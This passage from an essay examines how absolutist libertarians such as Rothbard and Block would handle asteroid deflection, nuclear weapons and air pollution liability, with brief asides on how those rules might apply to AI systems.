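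The danger is real. An object from space exploded over Siberia in 1908. The same blog post quotes the astronomer Chris Impey's estimate that a rock hundreds of metres across hits Earth roughly every 100,000 years and devastates an area the size of England. In *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (Marginal Revolution, 2009), Alex Tabarrok, who is also an economist at George Mason University, wrote that large strikes are rare but one could kill billions of people, so a person's lifetime risk of dying in one is about the same as the risk of dying in a commercial plane crash.

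Wanting to call the danger unlikely can also distort a person's judgement of the facts. John Q (2011), in *The Onion meets Poe's Law*, joked that libertarians would soon deny that asteroids exist, on the grounds that nothing requiring government action can be a fact. An absolutist who rejects the remedy does have a motive to doubt the danger.

A reader of the social-democratic blog gave a more practical answer: people would pay for deflection voluntarily. The blogger conceded that they might, but replied that if they did not, absolutists would still have to prefer extinction to a tax. The principle does imply this. But if voluntary payment were reliable, following the principle would never lead to any deaths, so it matters whether people would pay.

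### Why people might not pay

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who have not paid. Tabarrok and Tyler Cowen use asteroid deflection as the example in their textbook. A company that saves the earth cannot save only its customers. Each person therefore has a reason to free ride, keeping his money and hoping that others will pay.

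The reader who thought people would pay asked why they should be too stupid to contribute but clever enough to vote for a tax. A vote for the tax helps to make everyone pay, while a $100 gift covers only a hundred-millionth of a $10 billion project. A person can therefore want the asteroid deflected, vote for the tax and give nothing, without being stupid.

Murphy proposed that people each pledge $100 to whichever company averted the danger, with success decided by a 95% vote of listed astronomers and physicists. He thought at least 100 million people would pledge, for a prize of $10 billion, and investors would then back the most promising projects. The organisers would publish the names of those who had pledged, so that others could shun people who could afford to pledge but refused. Since nobody pays for a failure, people needn't fear wasting money on a bad rocket. They would still have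 a reason to free ride, and the plan relies on shame to overcome it. An absolutist may use shame freely, because he forbids only force. Shame does get people to contribute in a village, but it is much less certain to work on 100 million strangers.

Murphy's estimate also assumes that destruction is imminent, and by then it may be too late. A commenter under John Q's post observed that little can be done about an asteroid without many years of warning. People would have to pay while the asteroid was still faint and had only a small chance of hitting anything, and most of them would find it easy to put off paying.

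Insurance does not solve the problem. A contributor to a futurist mailing list suggested that companies selling asteroid insurance would pay for deflection to avoid paying claims. Sullivan (2011), in *libertarian (asteroid) defense*, replied that insurers prefer small, frequent losses spread over many places, and asked who would make or receive payments after the end of the world.

Governments also have a mixed record here. In 2009 Tabarrok wrote that neither the market nor government was providing deflection. He added that Congress had told NASA to find 90% of the objects 140 metres or more across without giving it new funds. An earlier Mises Institute article, *Keep Your Laws Off My Asteroid!*, argued that government grants would steer scientists towards the government's favourite methods and crowd out better ones. But in 2022 NASA successfully tested deflection on a real asteroid, using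 taxpayers' money. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a study of the dangers of moving asteroids and comets, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's judgement that no other risk to human survival is "as well-handled".

### Tabarrok's contract

The best answer available to an absolutist comes from a non-absolutist, Tabarrok (1998). *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* describes a town that must build a six-foot dike to stop a flood. A townsman who works alone wastes effort worth 100. He gains 900 if he helps the others build the dike, but 950 if they build it without him. He may therefore stay at home either because he fears that the others will not come or because he expects to benefit from their work if they do.

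Suppose the mayor announces that work will start only if everyone agrees to help. Free riding is then impossible, because one refusal stops the dike. But a townsman who expects a neighbour to refuse gains nothing by agreeing, and he will not bother if it means walking to the town hall. So everyone may stay at home because each expects somebody else to refuse. An ordinary assurance contract, in which people promise to pay only if enough others do, has this weakness.

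Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a payment to those who agreed if the plan fails. Suppose that deflecting a small asteroid costs 100, and that ten people each value the deflection at 15. An organiser asks each of them for 11 and promises to go ahead only if all ten pledge. If anyone declines, nobody pays, and the organiser gives 1 to each person who pledged. Each of the ten then faces these gains:

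| What the other nine do | Gain from pledging | Gain from declining |
|---|---|---|
| All nine pledge | 15 − 11 = 4 | 0 |
| At least one declines | 1 | 0 |

Pledging is a dominant strategy, meaning that it pays better whatever the others do. Nobody needs to trust anybody else, provided the organiser has 9 in reserve and a court can hold him and the signers to the contract. All ten pledge, and the organiser collects 110, spends 100, keeps 10 and never has to pay the bonus. Tabarrok compares the bonus offer to a promise to repay every depositor in a bank run, which costs nothing because it prevents the run.

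This shows that an absolutist need not always choose between a tax and disaster. The contract even funds a project that Caplan would not tax anyone for, since benefits of 150 at a cost of 100 fall well short of five to one. According to Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), the economists Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas tested such contracts experimentally and found that they increased the provision of public goods. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok, who has since worked with them on further laboratory tests, still claims only that the mechanism can produce "some types" of public goods.

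### One refusal, or a hundred million signatures

The contract works in the example because all ten must sign and all ten want the asteroid deflected. Suppose one of them regards it as God's judgement and will not interfere at any price. The other nine pledge, the organiser pays them 1 each, and the asteroid lands. An organiser who knew about the refusal would never offer the contract, because people could pledge just to collect the bonus. A commenter on *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* feared that some might sabotage a contract to make sure they got the bonus.

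The organiser could require nine signatures instead of ten. Nine pledges of 11 bring in only 99, so he would have to ask for 12. Each signer then gains 3, while the one person who stays out gains 15, so everybody would rather be that person. Tabarrok shows that when a contract doesn't need everyone's signature, exactly the required number sign in every stable outcome in which people don't choose at random. But he does not show which nine will sign. Ten neighbours could meet and decide that, which would be impossible for millions of strangers.

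Requiring everyone to sign would almost certainly fail on that scale. If one person in a million refuses on principle, ten people will almost certainly all sign, but 100 million almost certainly won't. If the organiser requires somewhat fewer signatures, the contract looks likely to succeed, and a person who expects success does better to decline and get the protection free. If too many people decline, the contract looks likely to fail, and signing for the bonus becomes attractive again. In Tabarrok's main example with many people whose preferences differ and are unknown, the contract succeeds only about half the time. That might be good enough for a bridge, because the organiser can try again next year.

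People's unknown preferences also limit how much money the contract can raise. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* examines the case in which each person's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. Apart from the payments, a person's reason to sign is the chance that her signature decides the outcome. That chance is about 8% with 100 people, 4% with 400, and about 1 in 12,500 with 100 million. The organiser's expected takings therefore grow only with the square root of the number of people, not in proportion to it, as Tabarrok's paper claims. If 100 million people value deflection at anything from nothing to $100, it is worth about $5 billion to them in total, but by this formula the contract would raise about $200,000 on average, after bonuses and before the cost of the rocket.

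The formula is less damaging if everybody values the good at some known minimum, and nearly everybody values staying alive at more than $100. But the minimum helps only if it holds for everybody, and someone who believes in divine judgement is an exception. A commenter on *Scaling laws* who had worked on the same problem concluded that "you still need a benefactor", and that may be the absolutist's best hope. Somebody with a fortune of $100 billion has a selfish reason to pay for the whole rocket if the asteroid would otherwise kill him, although two such people might each wait for the other to pay.

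The bonus is also worth little to people who expect to die soon after they receive it, so the organiser must set a deadline years before the impact. *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (2018) argues that strategic contributors to an online campaign with such bonuses would wait until the deadline to see whether others had funded the project.

Voluntary payments might well be enough, but nobody can guarantee it. If they fall short, the absolutist must let the asteroid hit. In the example with ten people, nine suffer because nobody may take 11 from the tenth. Block would honour whoever took it and then punish him, as he would the people who save the earth in his Martian example. Murphy reports that David Friedman, a libertarian economist, also acknowledges that taking the money violates rights but hopes people will do it anyway.

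### If somebody steered the rock

Volokh's distinction between a killer and a rock has a sound basis. A right is a claim against other people, and a rock has no duties. If a state exists only to enforce rights, it has nothing to enforce against an asteroid. But the same reasoning covers much more familiar deaths. One reader of John Q's post reported that Volokh also called starvation a natural cause, which government could address only for indirect reasons such as cheaper law enforcement. Another jokingly proposed telling people that asteroids contain spirits who hate freedom, so that the government could act against them. That story would attribute hostile intentions to the asteroid without changing the danger or the taxpayers.

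*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* warns that people who can push an asteroid away from the earth might also be able to push one towards it. Suppose that two identical rocks are approaching and that an enemy steered one of them. Volokh would let a government tax people to stop the steered rock, but not necessarily the other. The taxpayers are equally innocent in both cases. If it is wrong to tax them when nature threatens their neighbours, it is hard to see why somebody else's malice should make it right. On this point Rothbard's followers are more consistent than Volokh.

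For absolutist libertarians, it matters whether a crew is steering the asteroid because the victims may fight the crew and later sue it. They may kill the crew if they must and seize its property as restitution, but they gain no claim on bystanders. If the crew is dead or penniless and the asteroid is still coming, the victims need voluntary payments, just as they would against a natural asteroid. Tabarrok, who thinks contracts might fund bridges and harbours, allows in Cato Unbound that fleets and armies may require different institutions.

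Asteroids may also have owners one day. Tabarrok (2015), in *More on Asteroid Defense*, hoped that private companies would mine them, which could make it easier to defend the earth. A company that shifted an asteroid's orbit by mining it would have caused any impact that followed. A company that merely owned an asteroid already headed for the earth would be more like the owner of a tree that falls in a storm.

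People who try to deflect an asteroid can end up causing the harm themselves. A push that is too weak may move the point of impact from one country to another that was not in danger. A threshold deontologist could approve of moving it from a city of ten million to a village of ten. An absolutist could approve only if the villagers agreed, and otherwise would let them shoot down the rocket. Volokh would probably have to side with the villagers too, because on his view an asteroid hitting the city would violate nobody's rights, whereas steering it onto the village would violate the rights of everyone there.

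## Nuclear weapons: absolutism as a ban on mass killing

In the cases so far, the absolutist lets the disaster happen because he will not torture, kill or tax anyone to prevent it. Nuclear weapons partly reverse the positions, since governments try to prevent nuclear war by threatening to wage one. Collin (2026), in *Is this the age of strategic nuclear piracy*, counts more than 12,000 warheads in nine states. A threshold deontologist may accept a threat to burn enemy cities if it prevents a war that would kill more people. A strict follower of Rothbard has to reject both the threat and the taxes that pay for it.

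### What a defender may do to bystanders

Rothbard (1963) wrote *War, Peace, and the State* in answer to the conservative editor William F. Buckley, who had mocked libertarians for holding seminars on whether to take rubbish collection away from the cities while others faced the Soviet Union. Rothbard set out to derive a theory of war from the non-aggression principle, and he began with two private people. If Smith steals from Jones, Jones may use force to stop him and to catch him. Jones may not bomb a building with innocent people in it or fire a machine gun into the crowd where Smith is hiding, and anyone he endangers may resist him by force. He also may not steal to pay for the chase or conscript people to join it, and conscripting them would make him a worse criminal than Smith.

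The ban holds whatever the motive. Rothbard calls it "wrong and criminal" to invade another person's rights even to feed oneself, to save one's relatives, or to fend off a third man's attack. A court may later mitigate the guilt, but the act remains a crime. This sounds stricter than his lifeboat chapter, which leaves a drowning man to decide whether to seize a seat, though Rothbard may only mean that the act is legally wrong. He imagines Jones justifying himself with the slogan "give me liberty or give me death", and replies that it should have been "give me liberty or give them death", since the people who died were others.

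Rothbard then applied this to weapons. A man can murder with a rifle, but he can also aim it at an aggressor and hit nobody else. No one can do that with a nuclear weapon, and Rothbard thought the same of ordinary bombs dropped from aircraft. He allowed one exception, a vast territory where only criminals live. Otherwise, he argued, using nuclear weapons or threatening to use them is a crime that nothing can justify. He concluded that nobody should have them and that nuclear disarmament was the highest political good anyone could pursue.

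### Whether the number killed matters

In a footnote, Rothbard attacks Buckley and other conservatives for saying that killing millions is no worse than killing one man. He answers that the number makes a huge difference, since a murderer who has killed one person does something much worse if he goes on to kill dozens more. *Murray Rothbard on War and Foreign Policy* (Coyne and Yatsyshina, 2024) quotes a passage from *For a New Liberty* in which he goes further, saying that if the world were destroyed, libertarianism and all the other isms would be of no importance.

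An absolutist libertarian can consistently care a great deal about the number of victims while holding that no number justifies violating rights. She can say that a man who murders 100 people is guiltier than a man who murders one, without permitting anyone to murder one person to save 100. She can also decide what to campaign against first by the scale of the harm, because working against nuclear weapons instead of price controls violates nobody's rights.

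However, the footnote prevents Rothbard from defending absolutism by claiming that deaths do not add up. He therefore has to hold both that a million deaths are far worse than one and that nobody may kill one person to prevent them. His example does not help him defend this position, because the murderer in it ought to stop regardless of how many people would die.

### Block's test and the bomb in the basement

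If owning a pistol violates nobody's rights, then neither does owning a rifle, a machine gun, a bazooka or a tank, and it is not obvious why this reasoning should stop short of a nuclear bomb. Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, would allow only weapons that someone could use purely defensively. They would allow a bazooka because its user can confine the harm to the people he aims at, and they think the same is true of a howitzer, a battleship and a jet fighter. They would not allow a nuclear bomb in a city, because any explosion would kill bystanders, so its neighbours need not tolerate it.

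The test depends on how precisely a weapon can be aimed, even if people rarely aim it that well. Block and Block note that some supposedly "smart" missiles had been wildly inaccurate, but they think it too harsh to ban every weapon that sometimes misses. A machine gun is therefore legal even though a murderer can fire it into a crowd. On this test, Rothbard's condemnation of all aerial bombing looks too broad, at least now that a guided bomb can hit a single building. The test even permits some nuclear weapons. A footnote allows a very small one for use in a desert if the explosion would violate no one's rights, and a navy might make the same argument for a nuclear charge meant for a submarine in mid-ocean.

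Which weapons the law may ban depends on how crowded a place is. If 1,000 people lived evenly spaced across Jupiter, each could legally keep an atom bomb in the basement. In a world as packed as a full phone booth, the law could ban pistols and perhaps knives.

Asteroids are a problem for the test, because blowing one up before it reaches the earth would be a purely defensive use of a hydrogen bomb. Block and Block reply that few people could claim this excuse, because the owner would also need a rocket to deliver the bomb, and rockets cost billions. This is not very reassuring, since a rocket that can carry a hydrogen bomb into space can probably carry one to another continent.

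It is also hard to explain why the owner counts as an aggressor before he has done anything. Block and Block quote Rothbard's rule, from his work on air pollution, that people may do as they like short of an overt act of aggression. They imagine an art lover who wants an armed bomb in his city basement only to contemplate it. They argue that any reasonable neighbour would regard the bomb as a threat, and that a man may likewise shoot an actor who rushes at him with a rubber knife, yelling "Kill!" But the actor does something alarming, whereas the art lover only sits in his basement. They do not extend the ban to nuclear power stations, whose accidents also harm bystanders, because a power station is not a weapon. That distinction would also favour an AI system whose makers had not designed it to kill. Block and Block admit that they have no real solution for an owner who keeps the trigger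 a mile away from the bomb, or an inch away.

### Threatening innocent people to protect them

Most governments with nuclear weapons say they keep them so that nobody will use any. If the threat to use them works, the people it is aimed at survive, so an absolutist must explain why it is wrong to make a threat that may never be carried out.

*The Morality of Deterrence* (bionicmosquito, 2013), a post on a libertarian blog, summarises a book in which the Catholic thinkers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez answer this. They concede more than Rothbard does, accepting that the West almost certainly could not preserve its independence from the Soviet Union without nuclear deterrence, and that it had a serious duty to preserve it. But they hold that a government must leave a duty unfulfilled if it can fulfil it only by immoral means. They argue that deterrence is immoral because anyone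 who threatens to kill innocent people conditionally intends to kill them. A president cannot escape this by privately deciding never to launch, because the policy also needs submarine commanders and many others who are ready to carry out the threat.

Libertarians also care about who is threatened. A householder who warns burglars that he will shoot them threatens only the burglars, whereas nuclear deterrence is more like warning them that he will kill their children. Mises Wire's *Nuclear Weapons* adds that a robber uses his gun even if he never fires it, and that governments have therefore been using nuclear weapons almost constantly since their invention.

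The threat might still make the children safer. Joseph Newhard proposes that in a society without a state, private defence agencies should acquire nuclear weapons, prepare to strike an enemy's forces first and his cities in retaliation, and publicise that they have done so. He expects this to save lives on both sides. If he is right, the threat makes each enemy civilian less likely to die, much as pushing makes each person in Kowalczyk's suitcases safer. Rothbard's followers can rightly say that these civilians never agreed to be hostages, but they would also have to admit that respecting the civilians' rights puts their lives in greater danger.

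Newhard avoids this difficulty by limiting the non-aggression principle to the network of subscribers. A foreign child then has no claim against the agencies, but being a person is no longer enough to be protected by the principle. Robert Murphy, who opposed the asteroid tax, replied to Newhard in *Libertarian Law and Military Defense* (2017). He quotes Newhard's warning that strict non-aggression and unilateral nuclear disarmament would gravely weaken defence, but thinks that a free society would draw strength from its commitment to property and innocent life, and would probably find other ways to avoid war.

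### Disarming alone

Rothbard usually called for disarmament by all sides together. In *For a New Liberty*, he argues that rulers, like their subjects, have an interest in not being annihilated, and he claims that the Soviet Union accepted Western disarmament proposals in May 1955, which the West then abandoned. He considers having the United States scrap everything except its missile submarines, which would be enough to deter an attack, but rejects the idea because an accident or "madmen in power" could still upset the balance of terror.

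By proposing joint disarmament, Rothbard avoids the hardest question, which is what a government should do if its rival refuses. His principle implies that it should disarm anyway, because people do not lose their rights when their government commits crimes. According to Sagan's *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, the American Catholic bishops gave deterrence "strictly conditional acceptance" as a step towards disarmament. If the threat itself is a crime, Rothbard cannot allow a government to keep making it while it works towards disarmament.

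A political scientist warned in Reason's *Wishful Thinking Is No Defense* that libertarian policies such as unilateral disarmament "would be the death of us all". The philosopher Douglas Lackey, by contrast, thought disarmament might save lives. He estimates in *Immoral Risks* that a nuclear war between two armed sides would kill at least 15 times as many people as a nuclear attack on a country that had disarmed. If disarming unilaterally brought a 15% risk of such an attack, deterrence would have to keep the risk of a two-sided war below 1% to save lives, and Lackey did not believe that it reduced the risk that much.

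Rothbard's comparison leaves out the people who would die under occupation. In a 2009 Econlib post, Bryan Caplan called his case for staying out of foreign conflicts basically correct but thought he was absurdly generous to the Soviet Union. Caplan notes that surrender did not protect the Baltic peoples in 1940, and that Soviet occupation almost always brought mass murder, deportations and slave labour. If Caplan is right, unilateral disarmament could have led to many deaths even without a nuclear attack. Rothbard avoided that possibility by assuming the Soviets were cautious, whereas Finnis and his co-authors accept the danger and still condemn the deterrent threat.

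### Libertarians who want more nuclear states

Not all libertarians accepted Rothbard's conclusion. Reason's *The New Isolationism* quotes the Libertarian Party's demand for enough nuclear capacity to convince any aggressor that it could not survive a first strike on the United States. A Mises Institute post goes further and recommends nuclear weapons to small countries because they cost taxpayers less than a large army. It argues that Ukraine would have faced almost no risk of invasion if it had not given up the missiles on its territory in 1994. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 made that argument stronger, although Moscow had controlled the launch codes. But the lower cost to taxpayers does not reduce the threat the missiles pose to civilians.

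The most elaborate argument appears in a chapter by the French economist Bertrand Lemennicier in Hoppe's collection *The Myth of National Defense*. In his model, two countries dispute a prize worth V. If neither attacks, they share it, and if only one attacks, it takes everything. If both attack, each loses C. A ruler gains by attacking only if he thinks the chance of the other side attacking is below V/(2C + V). With a prize of 10 and a loss of 1,000, that threshold is about 0.5%, so even slight doubt about the other side's restraint is enough to deter an attack. With N armed countries the threshold falls to V/(NC + V), and Lemennicier concludes that everyone should welcome the spread of nuclear weapons.

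His own formula does not support that conclusion. Each country becomes less likely to attack as N rises, but more countries could attack. He multiplies each country's chance of attacking by the number of countries to find how often a conflict emerges, which gives NV/(NC + V). In the example this is 0.995% with two countries, and it rises towards 1% as more join. The high cost of war keeps the risk low, and adding countries does not reduce it. The model also assumes that rulers calculate, so it leaves out the accidental launches that worried the researchers he was criticising. It also leaves out stateless terrorists, whom nuclear weapons do little to deter, as the Independent Institute's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* observes.

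An arsenal can also endanger the people it is supposed to defend. In Econlib (2008), Caplan noted that Soviet citizens lived in constant danger of nuclear annihilation while their army was among the most powerful in the world, and that the danger disappeared when the Soviet state collapsed.

### Who would enforce the ban

An absolutist can let neighbours take a bomb out of a man's basement by force if keeping it there really is a threat. The neighbours may hire guards or form a militia. Mises Wire's *Ethics, State, and Just War* (2011) explains that Rothbard accepted private professional militias but ruled out conscription. The neighbours may find it hard to raise the money, because each has a reason to free ride. Defence against a foreign power, which Hummel calls the quintessential public good, raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

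Rothbard opposed one government disarming another by force. He condemned all wars between states because they tax the attacker's subjects and, with modern weapons, kill the other side's civilians. He wanted people to press their own governments to make peace and to disarm down to what a police force needs. He allowed private volunteers to help rebels overthrow an oppressive ruler, provided they harmed nobody else. Writing on Econlib in 2010, Caplan doubted that anyone could fight a successful war within these limits. Every viable army in history, he wrote, has taken resources by force and recklessly endangered civilians, so he thought libertarian principles lead in practice to pacifism. If he is right, absolutists cannot support any army to enforce the ban.

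The remaining option is agreements between governments, which Lemennicier compares to cartels because each member gains by cheating while the others comply. Rothbard relied on inspection and on the rulers' wish to survive, but a ruler who wants everybody to disarm may still want to hide a few bombs. According to the Independent Institute post, the writer Jonathan Schell argued that the larger powers could rebuild their weapons if anyone cheated, and that the prospect of retaliation would deter cheating. A follower of Rothbard cannot use this argument, since a promise to rebuild and retaliate is still a threat against innocent people.

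The post gives a figure of 25,000 nuclear weapons worldwide, about twice the present number, so governments do sometimes get rid of them. Coyne and Yatsyshina say ordinary citizens are crucial to disarmament, and an absolutist can join their campaigns without coercing anyone. A government can scrap its own warheads without conscripts, and it needs less tax money once it has paid to dismantle them. But it cannot force a rival to disarm without the kind of war Rothbard condemned.

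## Air pollution: Rothbard's rules on risk, proof and liability

A factory owner does not mean to poison the neighbours, but over the years the fumes may kill as many people as a bomb. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (*Cato Journal*, 1982), Rothbard asked whether the owner commits aggression and what a court may do about it. The article deals with harm that is gradual, uncertain or shared among many people, so his followers would also have to start from it if they asked what to do about AI.

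### The overt act

Rothbard limits the law to physical invasions of people and their property because he thinks "harm" is too vague a standard. A man suffers badly when someone else wins the woman he was about to marry, and so does a razor manufacturer when a rival sells a better blade, but neither may use the law to stop it. An owner has a right to the physical integrity of his property but not to its value, which depends on how other people choose to spend their money.

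Rothbard holds that people may defend themselves before a blow lands, but only once the aggressor has begun an overt act. He takes his test for such an act from Randy Barnett, a libertarian legal scholar. The act must go beyond preparation and tend directly, "in some substantial degree", towards the crime, so it has to be more than risky. Pointing a gun at someone qualifies, while frowning at him from across the street does not. Barnett also required an intent to commit a crime but, according to a footnote, later called this an error. With that requirement, the test would never apply to a polluter who meant no harm.

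Rothbard says "simple possession of a weapon" is not an assault either. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that nobody may own nuclear weapons, and it seems to protect the art lover with a bomb in his basement, whom Block and Block wanted to disarm. Fegley and Dominiak, in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, likewise object that whether a neighbour feels threatened cannot determine whether the owner has committed aggression.

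Rothbard holds people liable for harm they cause in mistaken self-defence. In *Courvoisier v. Raymond* (1896), a storekeeper facing a riot shot a plainclothes policeman who had come to help him. The jury found for the policeman, but the appeal court sided with the storekeeper because he had acted as a reasonable man would. Rothbard agrees with the jury. He argues that the policeman had attacked nobody and would have been entitled to shoot the storekeeper in self-defence, so the storekeeper must have been the aggressor, however sincere his fear. Rothbard applies the same strict liability to polluters.

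### Can the law reduce risk?

Waiting for an overt act exposes people to danger, but Rothbard argues that letting them strike earlier would not remove it. A person who has to wait runs more risk from attackers, but less risk that an excitable neighbour will mistake him for one and shoot him. Rothbard concludes that the law can only move risk from one person to another, so it needs some principle other than reducing risk to decide who bears it. He also holds that risk is subjective, so nobody can measure it, compare it between people or add it up. In his view, people may pool their risks through insurance, but no group may force another to bear its risks.

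These two arguments undermine each other. If nobody can add up risks, nobody can know that the total stays the same when the law moves them around. Some rules do seem to reduce the total. A law that makes lorry drivers test their brakes takes their time and money, but it adds less danger for them than it removes for children crossing the road. Insurers also have to estimate risks before they can price the policies that Rothbard recommends. He could drop both arguments and say that officials may not coerce someone who has not begun to attack anybody, however accurately they measure the danger. That position is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already accept the non-aggression principle.

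Rothbard applies the principle to building codes. If a building collapses, the victims may sue the builder, but no inspector may impose rules on builders beforehand. Rothbard also objects that a builder who has satisfied the inspectors often escapes liability when his building collapses. That is a good reason to abolish this defense, but a legislature could do so and keep the inspectors. Rothbard's alternative does nothing for the people inside a building until after it collapses, and anyone who fears an AI catastrophe will have the same complaint.

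### Proof and causation

Rothbard would hold polluters strictly liable, but his rules of proof make it hard for their victims to win. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff wins if her claim is more likely true than not. Rothbard calls this 51% standard "scarcely better than random chance" and demands proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because an award of damages is also coercion. If the court is still unsure, it must do nothing. He thinks it far better to let an act of aggression go unremedied than to coerce an innocent person.

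Suppose ten plaintiffs each have a 90% chance of being right, and the court considers that too low for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It dismisses all ten cases, probably leaving nine victims without compensation to spare one innocent defendant. An absolutist can defend this because a court that condemns an innocent person violates his rights, while a court that wrongly dismisses a case only fails to repair someone else's violation. However, Rothbard rejects proof "beyond a scintilla of doubt" as unrealistic. He therefore accepts that courts will sometimes coerce the innocent, which makes him vulnerable to Huemer's puzzles about risk.

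In a footnote, Rothbard supports doing nothing by quoting the nineteenth-century anarchist Benjamin Tucker, who opposed using force when it is hard to tell whether someone is an invader, unless people urgently need force to survive. Absolutists usually reject emergency exceptions of this kind. Rothbard does not comment on Tucker's exception, and one quotation hardly shows that he accepted it.

The plaintiff must also prove strict causation, which Rothbard understands in the everyday sense of "A hit B". Statistical correlation is not enough. Many smokers never get lung cancer and many people with lung cancer never smoked, so he thinks the higher rate among smokers cannot show that a husband's smoking gave his wife the disease. He quotes the legal scholar Milton Katz on the same problem in pollution cases. A plaintiff who proved that a factory had polluted the air in his home would still have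 to show that the pollution, rather than something else such as cigarettes, had caused his emphysema.

### Employers, road owners and dogs

Rothbard rejects vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for wrongs that his employees commit at work. American courts would hold a bus company liable if its driver forced a competitor's bus into a ditch to help the business, even without the company's consent. Rothbard thinks they do this because employers have more money. He says that only individuals act, not corporations, so each person should answer for his own acts, and an employer should be liable only if he directed the wrong.

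The legal scholar Richard Epstein, whose theory of strict liability Rothbard otherwise admired, thought that an employer who gains from his workers' activities should also bear the losses. Rothbard replied that worker and employer both gain from the wage contract, and that the employer already loses money if he hires badly. This is a weak reply, because the injured person was not a party to the contract and gained nothing from it. If the worker cannot pay, the victim goes without restitution.

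Rothbard departs from his own rule when he discusses cars. He blames each car's owner for its fumes, not the manufacturer, who cannot know how the buyer will use the car. But suing every motorist for a tiny amount of pollution is impractical. Rothbard answers that all roads would be private in a libertarian society. Neighbours could sue a road's owner for fumes that drift onto their land, and he would protect himself by setting emission rules for the cars he lets in.

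This is ingenious, but the road owner neither drives the cars nor orders anyone to pollute. If he is liable for the drivers he admits to his land, it is not obvious why a bus company should not be liable for the drivers it sends out. In a footnote, Rothbard also holds the owners of dogs and cattle responsible for what their animals do. The absolutist will have to decide whether liability for an AI agent's actions should follow the rule for employees or the rule for animals.

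### The six conditions applied

Rothbard also holds that a polluter can earn a right to pollute by getting there first. An airport that makes noise over empty land homesteads the right to make that much noise, and people who later build houses nearby can sue only over any increase. Rothbard praises a New York court for ruling against a woman who had moved to an industrial district and then tried to close a coke oven across the street. She moved there knowingly, but any children born to her there would not have chosen it. Rothbard calls the polluter's right absolute, yet he does not explain how a factory could homestead a right to pollute the lungs of people who are not yet born.

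The other rule distinguishes pollution that people can see, smell or touch from pollution they can't. Radio waves cross everybody's land without interfering with its use, and Rothbard did not want to outlaw broadcasting. He therefore counts smoke and bad smells as invasions in themselves, but counts invisible gases and low-level radiation as invasions only once someone proves they do harm. Lester objects that low-level radiation is objectively invasive, even if only trivially.

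Rothbard lets a victim of pollution recover damages and obtain an injunction, a court order to stop, subject to six conditions:

1. The polluter has not already earned a right to pollute by prior use.
2. If the pollution is invisible and the senses cannot detect it, the plaintiff must prove actual harm.
3. The burden of proof rests on the plaintiff.
4. She must prove strict causation from the defendant's acts to her injury.
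5. She must prove all this beyond a reasonable doubt.
6. Only the people who committed the act are liable, so there is no vicarious liability.

Suppose that black smoke from a new factory drifts over an older garden. Under Rothbard's rules, the gardener only has to prove where the smoke came from, because visible smoke is an invasion even if it doesn't damage her plants. The court must then order the factory to stop, even if the whole town depends on it for work. Mises Wire discusses the complaint that a few victims could close a factory that benefits society. Rothbard would accept that result, and he was glad that courts were abandoning a 1919 Georgia decision that excused pollution necessary to "the progress of society".

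Suppose that 1,000 factories give off an invisible gas, and cancer deaths in the region rise from 1,000 a year to 1,200. Even if statisticians could prove that the gas causes 200 deaths a year, they could not tell which 200. The chance that the gas caused any given patient's cancer would be 1 in 6, too low even for an ordinary civil court. For the chance to reach 95%, the gas would have to multiply the number of deaths by 20, and Rothbard might still dismiss the figure as mere probability.

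If one patient's family somehow proved that the gas had killed her, they would have to divide the damages among the factories in proportion to each one's contribution. Unless the factories had acted together, any of them could insist on a separate trial. If the damages were $5 million and the 1,000 factories had contributed equally, each would owe $5,000, which is probably less than the trial would cost. The factories can therefore go on killing 200 people a year, even though a single gardener can close a factory for dirtying her beans.

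### A million small emitters

Caplan made a similar objection in a 2009 post on Econlib, contrasting the 1982 article with *For a New Liberty* (1973), where Rothbard had wanted courts to forbid anyone to inject pollutants into the air. In a passage quoted by the Niskanen Center, Rothbard called air pollution that injures others "aggression pure and simple", and he compared complaints about the cost of a ban to the argument that abolishing slavery would make cotton more expensive. Caplan argued that Rothbard vacillates between two extremes. The ban would seem to forbid breathing, since people breathe carbon dioxide on each other without consent. Under the six conditions, a million people could pollute at once "with impunity", because nobody could prove that any one of them caused any one injury.

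Rothbard had anticipated part of this objection. An economist had complained that it is almost always impossible to prove which emitter did the damage, and Rothbard answered that if so, we must "assent uncomplainingly", because he thought utilitarian considerations must always give way to justice. His position is consistent, just as one can condemn burglary and still let a burglar go for lack of evidence. But a detective may still find the burglar, whereas evidence of which cancers the gas caused may not exist. Rothbard held, even in the lifeboat case, that violators always answer for what they did. That claim fails here in practice because no court can enforce the rights the patients still have.

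A commenter on the post at Bet On It, Caplan's newsletter, suggested that harm is harm whether it is measured individually or statistically, and that groups of potential victims could sue over statistical harm. Rothbard's rules exclude such suits, because he rejects statistical proof and any class action that binds people who have not chosen to join. He does allow voluntary cooperation, and he mentions one case where it worked. After the drug MER/29 left the market in 1962, patients brought about 1,500 lawsuits, and most of their lawyers set up a shared committee. Those who joined usually did better than the others. But those patients had one manufacturer to sue, and cooperation would not help a pollution victim prove which of a million emitters had made her ill.

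Caplan asked what would be so awful about permits to pollute that companies could buy and sell. McGee and Block's *Pollution Trading Permits as a Form of Market Socialism* objects that such permits are a form of market socialism. Huemer has defended taxes on pollution. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he notes that each car journey imposes "a tiny expected harm on a huge number" of people and animals, including future generations. The state could tax drivers for that harm without identifying any particular victim. Rothbard cannot accept either scheme, because both would coerce people whom no court has found guilty.

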